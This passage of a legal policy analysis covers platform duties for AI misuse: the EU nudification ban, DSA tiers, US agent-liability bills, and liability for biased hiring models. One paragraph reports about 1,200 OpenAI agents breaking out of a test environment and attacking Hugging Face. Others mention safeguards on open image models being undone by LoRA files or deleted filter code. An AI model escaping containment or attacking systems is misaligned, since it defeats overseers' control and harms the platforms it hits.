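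Shultz and colleagues want app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars to have due-diligence duties, partly through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law. Due diligence usually means checking customers before serving them and again when something looks wrong. An app store would examine what an app does before listing it, a payment firm would find out what it is collecting money for, and a host or registrar would establish who its customer is. Search engines would have to remove all results from a domain once the authorities had seized it. Shultz and colleagues also recommend extending the EU's ban on nudification apps to gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which would affect platforms that host models.

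### Duties that people have proposed

The main proposal for platforms that store and list models is screening. Kamachee and colleagues want hosts to look for models designed for NCII or child abuse images without waiting for reports, and the best time to look is at upload. The simplest version checks titles, tags and sample pictures, so it would miss disguised files. EU lawmakers would also have to reconcile a duty to screen every upload with the DSA's ban on general monitoring duties.

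Identity checks on uploaders might deter people from disguising files, because uploaders have more to lose if the platform knows who they are. Shultz and colleagues complain that the operators of abusive sites are anonymous or offshore, and they want hosts and registrars to carry out due diligence, which points towards such checks. On a model platform, the checks would also burden many innocent uploaders, some of whom have good reasons to use a pseudonym. A narrower rule could require checks only for those who upload models of real people.

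Restricted access, such as the registration system that a doctor proposed for GPT-4chan, puts the burden on downloaders. Kamachee and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer first offers a model as a limited test or allows fine-tuning only through its own servers. The developer then fixes the problems that appear before publishing the weights. The developer controls this process, but a host could require it before listing a risky model.

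A requirement to check datasets would apply to platforms that host training data. LAION-5B, a larger successor to the image collection described earlier, came out in March 2022. In December 2023 a researcher found child abuse material in it. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, and until then developers kept training on the original. Comparing the images with lists of known abuse images might have caught some of this material at the start, but the dataset consists of links, so a host would have had to download the images to check them.

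Platforms that run models could be required to provide safeguards by default. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* recommends that companies offering generators use clean training data, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, monitor use and keep updating their defences. A comparable duty would require Hugging Face to filter prompts and outputs on every image demo on Spaces, unless the demo's creator had a good reason to switch the filter off.

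A "failure to prevent" law would penalise platforms for breaching any of these duties. Shultz and colleagues borrow the idea from Britain, where a company can commit an offence if an employee or agent pays a bribe or commits fraud for its benefit and the company had no proper procedures to stop it. An uploader does not work for the platform in that sense, so lawmakers would have to decide whose conduct the platform answers for. The British model also includes a defence, under which a platform with reasonable safeguards would not be liable for an abusive file that got past them.

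### Proposals in the US Congress

In September 2026 American senators pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Their main concern was hacking by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill on 29 September and chaired a hearing on the subject the next day. The bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

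According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the main federal law against hacking. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they had not taken reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that their agent could hack. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the bill, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it a day later as still planned.

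These accounts refer to developers and operators, and neither term clearly covers a platform that stores an agent's weights for others to download. A platform that runs agents for its customers might count as an operator if the word means the owner of the machines rather than the person who set the task. A platform that publishes its own agents would be a developer. In one of the incidents behind the bill, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked a hosting platform, Hugging Face.

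At the hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm said that hacking laws could be of limited use against agents because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. LaCasse reports that Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious injury. Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, so the bill may struggle to pass.

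Most related proposals also focus on developers. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025 to apply product liability law to AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, a deployer could be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, which would seem to exclude a repository that distributes an unaltered file. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports a debate over letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps against harm. According to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026), Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October to make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

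The STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The Act would clearly cover a site that stores such images, but it is less clear whether it would cover a site that stores a model able to make them.

### Objections to a duty to prevent

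A duty to prevent misuse would be hardest on small sites. Kamachee and colleagues concede that staged release, for example, may be harder for small developers and academics than for large companies. Other checks take fairly little work. If a moderator spent five minutes on each of the 29,000 models in Kamachee and colleagues' search, the job would take about 2,400 hours, or more than a year of one person's work. Hugging Face could afford that, and a hobby site would have far fewer files to check. Testing what each model can produce would cost much more.

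A platform that faces penalties for missing abuse is also likely to delete lawful models, as free-speech groups warn. Words such as "teen" and "realistic" appear in many innocent titles, and testing the model may not help, because making consensual sexual images takes nearly the same capabilities as making abusive ones. In CIVICUS LENS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, describes a similar danger with chatbots, where a broad duty to report users to the police could push companies to refer ambiguous cases. Some hate-speech detectors also disproportionately flag African American English. Machado recommends a clear threshold, human review and redress for people the system wrongly flags. On a model platform, a moderator could ask for evidence of consent before deleting a model of a real person, though this would make moderation more expensive.

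Critics can also fairly complain that "foreseeable" and "reasonable" give a platform very little guidance on what to build. The AI LEAD Act does not prescribe steps, so companies would have to learn from lawsuits which measures were enough. Ohm, speaking about AI developers, called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. Courts may be able to adapt it over several decades, but that is little help to a company choosing a filter this year. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a list of measures for each platform function and updating it as the technology changes.

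Others doubt that prevention on one site achieves anything when another site will host the same file. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and answer it with evidence from digital piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is imperfect, because someone who might pirate a film can buy it instead, but there is no legal substitute for a fake nude of a classmate. Still, extra effort probably discourages casual users in both cases, and many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill.

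Leaving prevention to the platforms' own rules has not worked well. Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent, yet some models that users had moved there from Civitai stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. Machado points out that a company can change a voluntary commitment at any time and that its competitors don't have to adopt the same one.

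### What small and large hosts would owe

Gorwa and Veale hope that platforms can become a "careful, fair, and proportionate" point of regulation. To be proportionate, a platform's duties should depend on what it does as well as on its size. The DSA places its heaviest duties on the largest services, but Shultz and colleagues find most of the harm on small sites, so exempting all small companies would excuse some of the worst offenders. Even two people running an image generator should have to check its prompts and outputs, and should close it if they cannot.

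A hobby site with three staff, 5,000 LoRA files and no generator would owe much less. It could ask uploaders whether a model depicts a real person and whether that person agreed, check titles and sample pictures automatically, and have a person review doubtful uploads. It could keep a digital fingerprint of every file it removes, to block identical copies uploaded under other names. It would not have to test weights or verify everyone's identity. If a well-disguised file got through, the site would become liable only after learning what the file was.

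A host with millions of models can reasonably do more. It could verify the identity of people who upload models of real people, test the most popular image and video models, check datasets before publishing them, and employ enough moderators to decide appeals within days. For a general-purpose model from a known developer, it could require the developer's test results instead of repeating the tests. It would still miss some abusive files, and if it had to pay for every miss, it might well stop accepting image models. A court should therefore ask whether the host's checks were reasonable.

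## Laws that place misuse duties on platforms

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban comes closer than any other EU law to the duty to prevent misuse that campaigners want. But lawmakers aimed it at companies that offer image generators, and how far it applies to sites that store other people's models, such as Hugging Face, depends on a few definitions in the AI Act. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers those sites more clearly, though for most of them its duties begin when somebody complains.

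### The ban in Article 5

Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that the EU prohibits, such as social scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two points to the list in July. Point (ba) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) prohibits the same acts for AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. This material can include realistic images of children who do not exist.

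Lawmakers wrote the ban in point (ba) narrowly. It covers depictions of the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, so it does not apply to a tool that makes a picture of a colleague in a bikini. Grok users requested many such pictures in January 2026. The ban also excludes cartoons and edits that make an existing picture no more explicit, such as a new background behind a nude.

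Point (bb) has an exception for people with a "without right" defence under national law. This can protect police investigators and testers who try to make a model produce abuse images to see whether it complies with the ban. A platform that wants to test uploaded models this way therefore has to check the criminal law of the country where it tests them.

Under Article 5(1a), a provider can break either ban by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. A provider can also break it by offering a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and produces the material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification. A single freak result would probably not count as reproducible, but one that the same prompt produces repeatedly would.

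A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the prohibited material, so accidental output does not count. The system can be a nudification tool or a lawful one whose safeguards the deployer has bypassed. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for a Swedish digital-rights group, argues that someone who makes such pictures on a home computer also breaches Article 5. However, the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which suggests that Article 5 does not cover them. In practice, national criminal law will deal with most people who make such pictures at home, as Alexandersson also expects.

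Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two amounts is the limit, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A nudification company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. Individuals can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

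### What counts as a safeguard

Recital 12 of the amending regulation gives examples of safeguards. (Recitals explain a law and guide the courts, but they create no duties of their own.) Two of the examples change the model itself: cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. The rest mostly work while somebody is running it:

- safe prompt design and output controls
- guardrails that check prompts at runtime
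- classifiers and filters for content
- restrictions on use
- detection of abuse
- notice-and-action procedures

A company that runs its own generator can use all of these measures. A developer who publishes weights can rely mainly on the two that change the model, and someone competent at fine-tuning can undo even those. The developer can attach use restrictions to the weights only as licence terms, which people who release derived models sometimes drop.

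The text is less clear about how well the safeguards have to work. Article 5(1a) requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material. The recital is less strict and accepts state-of-the-art measures that either prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. If users of a popular service make a million attempts at a fake nude and its filter stops 99% of them, the service still produces 10,000 pictures. That looks like a failure under the article, but it might pass under the recital if no other service's filter does better. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, notes that OpenAI and Google already block such prompts and that people can get round the blocks.

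Providers must also anticipate foreseeable ways around a safeguard that need no significant technical modification, and correct misuse that they observe or that others report. The recital accommodates open-source releases by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released and distributed the system. A developer could, for example, publish a safer version and ask repositories to take down the old one.

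The recital sets higher expectations for providers that keep "effective control" over a system, "for instance through a platform or a web interface". Their safeguards could include tracking and reporting misuse, within the limits of privacy law. This fits the argument that duties should grow with control, but it applies only to companies that are already providers, and a host does not become a provider just by having control.

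Alexandersson objects that the EU now regulates what a technology can create as well as what people may spread, and that a tool can hardly determine whether the person in a photograph has consented. According to the recital, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability, but they must add safeguards before offering it. A system intended for intimate pictures must include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A general-purpose service will find it easier to refuse all nudes of real people, including consensual ones. Alexandersson's worry about overblocking is therefore reasonable, though a user whose request is refused loses far less than a victim of nonconsensual images.

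### Who places a model on the market

Under the AI Act, placing a system on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Putting a system into service means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself. A developer that places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name is the provider.

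Releasing a model through a repository can count as placing it on the market. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which give repositories, cloud services and programming interfaces as examples of ways to do this. If one company develops a model and uploads it to a repository run by another, the developer is the provider under the same guidelines, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines concern a different part of the Act, but the definition of a provider is the same throughout.

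A repository might instead be a distributor, the Act's term for a business that passes on a system someone else has supplied. That would change little, because the Act's duties for distributors concern high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, and the prohibition in Article 5 covers placing a system on the market but does not mention its later distribution.

Article 5 also applies to AI systems rather than to models alone. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a guide to the general-purpose rules, explains that a model becomes a system only when someone combines it with other components, such as a user interface. So the ban may not cover a file of weights on a repository until someone adds an interface, such as a text box and a button.

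The commercial-activity condition creates another gap. A hobbyist who gives away fine-tuned models may not be engaged in commercial activity, although one who earns money from bounties probably is. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its duties, but not systems that Article 5 prohibits, so an open-source licence does not protect either hobbyist.

### The nudification app

The Act is easiest to apply to a nudification website. The operator is the provider because it offers a complete system under its own name, usually for money. Under the Act, a system's advertising as well as its instructions can establish its intended purpose, and these sites advertise nudification. The Act also covers operators outside the EU if they serve customers in the EU, though fines against them are harder to collect.

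The operators' likely defence is consent. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published in Indicator, reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main response to the law seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up in which users confirmed that they had consent. The user's confirmation does not show that the person in the photograph consented.

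Indicator also uploaded a photorealistic picture of a nonexistent woman or man to ten sites. None rejected it for its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Since the picture showed no real person, the sites did not break point (ba) by undressing it. But the test suggests that they would have treated a photograph of a real person the same way, unless they have a hidden check that can distinguish the two.

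At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If the label is accurate, the ban applies most clearly to the sites, which built the nudification systems. Whoever hosted the Qwen weights for download supplied a component with many other uses. Many of the sites also depend on services from Cloudflare and Google, but these companies are not providers of the systems either.

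### The general image model

A general image generator has a lawful purpose, so whether the ban applies depends on its safeguards. The ban works much as the drafters intended when a company runs the generator on its own servers. The company is the provider, abusive requests are foreseeable, and the company can filter prompts and pictures. Köver adds that the ban covers only the part of a larger system that generates the prohibited material, so a chatbot company could switch off image editing and keep the rest of its service.

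Open weights are much harder to classify. A developer who uploads only the weights may have supplied just a model, while one who also publishes ready-to-use software for generating images comes much closer to placing a system on the market. Misuse is foreseeable in both cases, as the history of Stable Diffusion shows, so the dispute will be about what counts as a significant technical modification.

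Suppose a developer removes all nudity from the training data, so the model cannot draw a convincing naked body. Somebody else then trains a LoRA file that restores the ability, and a teenager downloads the model and the file and combines them in a minute. Making the LoRA took technical work, but attaching it took almost none. If only the attaching counts, and it is treated as insignificant, nearly every open image model could fail the test because of files that strangers publish later. If making the LoRA counts too, the developer has a good defence and the responsibility moves to whoever made it.

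The German group AlgorithmWatch, which Köver cites, warned that making open-source developers liable for every misuse by others would cripple free research and leave the market to a few large companies. Köver thinks the final rules meet this concern because a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, has made a new system and is responsible for it. That is probably the better reading when the modification takes real work. It is less persuasive when the safeguard is a filter that anyone can disable by deleting one line of code, because under the recital, providers should expect easy circumvention.

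Whichever reading prevails, it applies to the developer. A repository that stores the model under the developer's name is not the provider, and the ban does not require it to check whether the developer added safeguards.

### The fine-tune on a repository

The LoRA trained on photographs of a schoolteacher, from the earlier example, has the worst purpose of any file on the site, but it fits the AI Act's definitions least well. It is neither an AI system nor a complete model, and its maker may have shared it for free.

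Alexandersson first calls it unclear whether the ban covers distributing weights alone, but then concludes that anyone who makes a LoRA in order to undress people is the provider of a prohibited system, and that uploading it is illegal. The argument for the stricter view is that a developer could otherwise avoid Article 5 by leaving out the interface. However, the Act distinguishes models from systems throughout, and courts tend to read a prohibition narrowly when it carries heavy fines. The cautious conclusion is that the ban covers anyone who packages the LoRA into a working tool, but it is unclear whether it covers someone who uploads only the file.

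On either view, the repository did not develop the LoRA and does not offer it under its own name, so its duties come from the DSA. If the upload breaches Article 5 of the AI Act, or national law on privacy or sexual offences, the file can be illegal content that the repository must deal with once someone reports it. The AI Act does not change the repository's protection from liability under DSA Article 6.

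EU criminal law may soon be clearer about models that produce child abuse images. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an international association of reporting hotlines, describes a provisional agreement of June 2026 to update the directive on child sexual abuse. The new text addresses AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce such material. "Adapted" describes fine-tuning well, though the text refers to systems rather than models. The Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt the update formally, and member states would then have to write it into national law.

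### The demo on the repository's hardware

A Hugging Face Space that lets visitors edit photographs has an interface as well as a model, so it is an AI system, and the ban could apply even to ordinary demos. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the watchdog AI Forensics found seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, which makes the result hard to call unforeseeable.

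The creator of the Space, whose name is on the page, is the most obvious provider. But if the creator is a hobbyist with no commercial activity, probably no one has placed the demo on the market in the Act's sense.

By definition, a provider must have developed the system, or had it developed, and must offer it under its own name. Hugging Face has done neither for most Spaces. The case for treating it as a provider too is that it runs the program on its own machines, shows it on its own website and sells faster hardware to creators, so the supply is arguably part of its business. It also has the "effective control" that recital 12 mentions. Hugging Face would be the provider of a demo that its own staff built and published, and Civitai would be the provider of an image generator that it assembled and offered under the Civitai brand.

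The platform is best able to add a filter to thousands of demos, but it probably has no duty to do so under the ban. The duty falls instead on individual creators, many of whom regulators could not find. A court could avoid this result by reading "has a system developed" broadly, but that reading would be strained when the platform never commissioned the demo.

### The draft guidelines

The European Commission published draft guidelines on the two bans on 2 December and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. They add to the 2025 general guidelines on Article 5, which the Commission described as non-binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. National regulators will probably follow the guidelines anyway.

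The Commission's announcement focuses on app stores and search engines as ways people reach nudification apps, and does not mention model repositories. For repositories, the most important questions for the final guidelines are whether a fine-tuned file without an interface can be a system, and who the provider is when one party writes a demo and another runs it. A clear answer to the second question would settle more than any change to the list of safeguards, because the safeguards bind only providers.

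### The Digital Services Act's tiers

The DSA applies to repositories whether or not they are providers under the AI Act. Its duties are cumulative and depend on what a service does and how many people use it.

Every host, however small, has the duties in Articles 16 to 18. Under Article 16, it must offer an easy electronic way to report illegal content. A full notice explains why the material is illegal, gives its exact location, states that the report is made in good faith, and includes the sender's name and email address. Someone reporting child sexual abuse material may leave out their name and email address. The host must confirm receipt, decide "in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the sender what it decided.

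Under Article 17, a host that removes or hides a file, or suspends an account, because the material is illegal or breaks the host's rules must tell the uploader why and explain how to contest the decision. The footballer fan whose meme model is removed would learn which rule he had broken. Under Article 18, a host that learns of information suggesting a serious crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or the courts. A model page offering images of a local child together with her address could well meet that description.

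None of these articles sets a fixed deadline for removal. Shultz and colleagues contrast this with the United States and the United Kingdom, which both require sites to remove intimate deepfakes within 48 hours. A European victim whose images stayed up for a week would have to argue that the removal was not timely.

The DSA places further duties on online platforms, which it defines as hosts that also disseminate users' material to the public. They must run an internal complaints system, prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers" (expert bodies approved by a national authority), and suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. These rules exempt firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A hotline with trusted-flagger status could help victims a good deal on a model repository, because its staff could learn to recognise files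 with names such as "Test model".

The heaviest duties fall on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as very large. Article 34 requires them to assess at least once a year how their service could spread illegal content, endanger children or contribute to gender-based violence, among other risks. They must also do this before launching a feature that could significantly change those risks. Article 35 requires them to address the risks with reasonable and effective measures, such as redesigning a feature, changing how results are ranked or moderating differently. Under Article 37, independent auditors check compliance. When the nudification ban took effect, the Commission used this part of the DSA to question Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudification apps from spreading.

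Hugging Face belongs in the middle layer because it publishes users' models, datasets and demos to anyone who visits and has too many employees for the small-firm exemption. At the start of 2026, the Commission had not designated it as a very large service. Its high download figures do not show whether it meets the threshold for that designation, because the threshold is based on the number of people who use a service, and programs fetch many of the files. Civitai also publishes users' models and pictures to anyone who visits, but its size could bring it close to the exemption.

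A repository designated as very large would have to assess whether its demos could be used to undress people in images, and address that risk, before any victim came forward. Without designation, Hugging Face has no clear duty under EU law to look for abusive models in advance, except where it is itself the provider of the system.

Regulation 2026/1744 makes the Commission responsible for supervising AI systems that form part of very large platforms or search engines under the AI Act as well as the DSA. The Commission starts from the risk assessments, safeguards and audits that the DSA already requires. This suits Grok, which people use inside the social network X, better than it suits a repository.

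### American removal and labelling rules

The main federal rule in the United States is the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required websites and apps that mainly offer a forum for user-generated content to accept removal requests. After a valid request, they have 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, with civil penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation.

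If the page for the LoRA of the schoolteacher displays fake nudes of her, she can require a covered site to remove those pictures within two days, but the LoRA itself could stay up. Civitai fits the definition of a covered site better than Hugging Face does, because Civitai has galleries of users' pictures and Hugging Face could argue that it mainly distributes software and data. The Minnesota law that xAI is challenging is closer to the EU approach, since it regulates the tool.

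California's AB 853, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, amends the state's AI Transparency Act to add a rule specifically for model repositories. It defines a hosting platform as a website or app from which Californians can download the source code or weights of a generative AI system. From 1 January 2027, such a platform may not knowingly make available a system that fails to place the required disclosures in the content it creates. These disclosures are hidden data that identify, among other things, the system and when it made the content. The Act sets civil penalties of $5,000 per violation.

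AB 853 removes the doubt about definitions that makes the EU ban hard to apply to repositories, because it explicitly covers sites that offer models for download and gives them a duty of their own. But that duty concerns labelling, and though a hidden mark may help an investigator trace a fake nude or a social network recognise one, it does little to help the woman in the picture.

The rule is also hard to apply to open-weight models. In many image generators, separate software adds the mark after the model has made the picture, so anyone who downloads the system can remove that step. A repository could check whether an uploaded system adds a mark as supplied, but it could not stop users from disabling it. Much will depend on how "knowingly" is interpreted, because a platform with millions of models could say that it had never tested the one in question, and this defence could discourage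 platforms from testing.

The EU has a similar labelling rule, but it applies to providers. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, they must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable form. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

### British offences and Chinese app-store checks

Britain has combined removal duties with criminal law. In February 2026, the government announced that online services would have to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report or face fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. By October, Shultz and colleagues had described the rule as newly enacted.

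The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, also created an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The definition covers information in electronic form that someone has made or adapted for this use, and this wording fits a LoRA file far better than the term "AI system" does. A repository that knew what such a file was for and kept supplying it would be taking a serious legal risk. After the Grok scandal, ministers said they would use the same bill to outlaw nudification tools for images of adults.

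The Online Safety Act 2023 already required services where users share material to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. One model platform, Civitai, responded by blocking visitors from Britain in July 2025, saying it could not manage the cost and legal risk of complying. British users lost access to lawful models as well as abusive ones, though those who knew how to use a virtual private network could get round the block.

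China's labelling measures for AI-generated content, in force since 1 September 2025, require app stores to ask developers, before listing an app, whether it generates content with AI. If it does, the store must check the developer's documents on labelling. The measures also forbid anyone to supply tools for maliciously removing or forging the labels. They contain no fines, and authorities handle violations under other laws.

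An app store that already reviews each app before listing it can add such a check with fairly little extra work. A repository that publishes uploads within seconds would have to change how it works to do so. The Chinese measures do not clearly apply to such a repository, since a model file is not an app.

The table sets out the main duties. For the British criminal offence, it gives the terms of the bill as the government introduced it.

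| Law | Who must act | Duty | When | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Do not offer systems intended for the prohibited images or lacking adequate safeguards; do not use a system to make them | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small and medium-sized firms) |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems | Mark output in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (lower for smaller firms) |
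| DSA, Articles 16–18 | Every host | Handle reports, explain removals, alert authorities to threats to life or safety | 17 February 2024 | 6% of turnover |
| DSA, Articles 34–35 | Designated services with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Four months after designation | 6% of turnover |
| US Take It Down Act | Sites and apps mainly for user-generated content | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours and look for identical copies | 19 May 2026 | Civil penalties of over $50,000 per violation |
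| California AB 853 | Sites offering generative AI systems for download | Do not knowingly offer systems that omit required disclosures | 1 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation under the AI Transparency Act |
| UK 48-hour rule | Online services | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Enacted in 2026 | 10% of worldwide revenue |
| UK offence on child abuse image generators | Anyone | Do not make, adapt, possess or supply one | Bill introduced in 2025 | Five years in prison |
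| China's labelling measures | App stores | Ask whether apps generate content with AI and check their labelling documents | 1 September 2025 | Set by other laws |

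## Who should answer for a biased model

Suppose a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The tool is built on a language model that a developer trained and published on Hugging Face. A software company downloaded the weights, fine-tuned the model on old hiring decisions and sold the result to 200 employers, one of which rejected a woman because of her low score. Nobody meant to discriminate, and each party can blame another that controlled part of the process.

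Lawmakers and courts differ on who should answer for a biased hiring model. New York City places the duty on the employer, while the EU places it mainly on the company that built the system. A federal court in California may hold a software vendor liable as an agent of the employers it serves. The current US government opposes new duties of this kind but wants AI models to be politically neutral.

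### The employer

The best reason to hold the deployer responsible is that it makes the decision. An employer that uses a model to score applicants knows what the job requires, who applied and how much the score counted. The same model may do no harm at a firm that interviews everybody and a great deal of harm at one that reads only the ten highest-scoring applications.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, follows this reasoning. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" their judgement about whom to hire or promote. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the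 results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The law has some large gaps. Auditors do not have to look at age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could cite that result in a discrimination suit. The city's rules also define "substantially assist" narrowly: the score must be the only criterion, outweigh every other criterion or overrule a conclusion that someone reached by other means. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview can therefore skip the audit. A vendor may arrange one audit for many customers, but it is the employer that breaks the law by using an unaudited tool.

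Colorado's more ambitious AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies complained about the cost, xAI sued, and on 14 May 2026, before the Act had taken effect, the governor signed a replacement. The new law drops that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that it also drops the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and relies mainly on notices and individual rights.

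The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education or essential public services. If the rejected woman lived in Colorado, the employer would have to tell her in advance that it used such a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it would have to describe the tool's role in plain language and tell her how to find out the tool's name, version and developer. She could correct wrong data about herself and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool and may not simply defer to it.

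With these rights, she would learn which model had ranked her, which would remove one obstacle to complaining about bias. She still would not know whether the model ranks women lower in general, because the law does not require anyone to test for that.

The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but its enforcement is uncertain. In xAI's case, a federal court barred the state's attorney general from beginning enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on the company's request for an injunction, and the order also covers the replacement law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. The attorney general's office has said that it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), representing the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing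 the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this statement is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations have asked for stronger rules.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notices and individual rights, and must usually first give a company 60 days to correct a violation. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one extra employee's time.

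### Contracts that pass on the liability

A small employer can do very little about a biased model. It cannot see the training data, it may receive too few applications to notice a pattern, and it usually signs the supplier's standard contract. In September 2026, the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. It argues that deployers often have less power and fewer resources, and are not in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

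This is the "cheapest cost avoider" argument applied to contracts. It works well for a defect in the model itself. A developer can discover that its model favours male engineers and correct this for every customer at once, whereas 200 employers would each have to discover it separately. But the developer cannot easily know that one hospital reads only the top 5% of scores, or that another has set the tool to penalise gaps in employment, which may count against women who took time off to have children. A rule that moved all responsibility to developers would give these employers little reason to be careful.

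Colorado's new law is a compromise. When someone sues under the state's discrimination laws over a decision that a tool influenced, the court divides the fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also voids any contract term that shifts the damages for one party's own discriminatory conduct to the other. A software company that sells the ranking tool for recruitment therefore could not require the employer to cover the company's share of the damages, though both may still buy insurance.

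The rule on contracts directly addresses the committee's complaint without deciding in advance who was at fault. But it helps only after someone has won a discrimination case, which the applicant still has to prove.

### The developer

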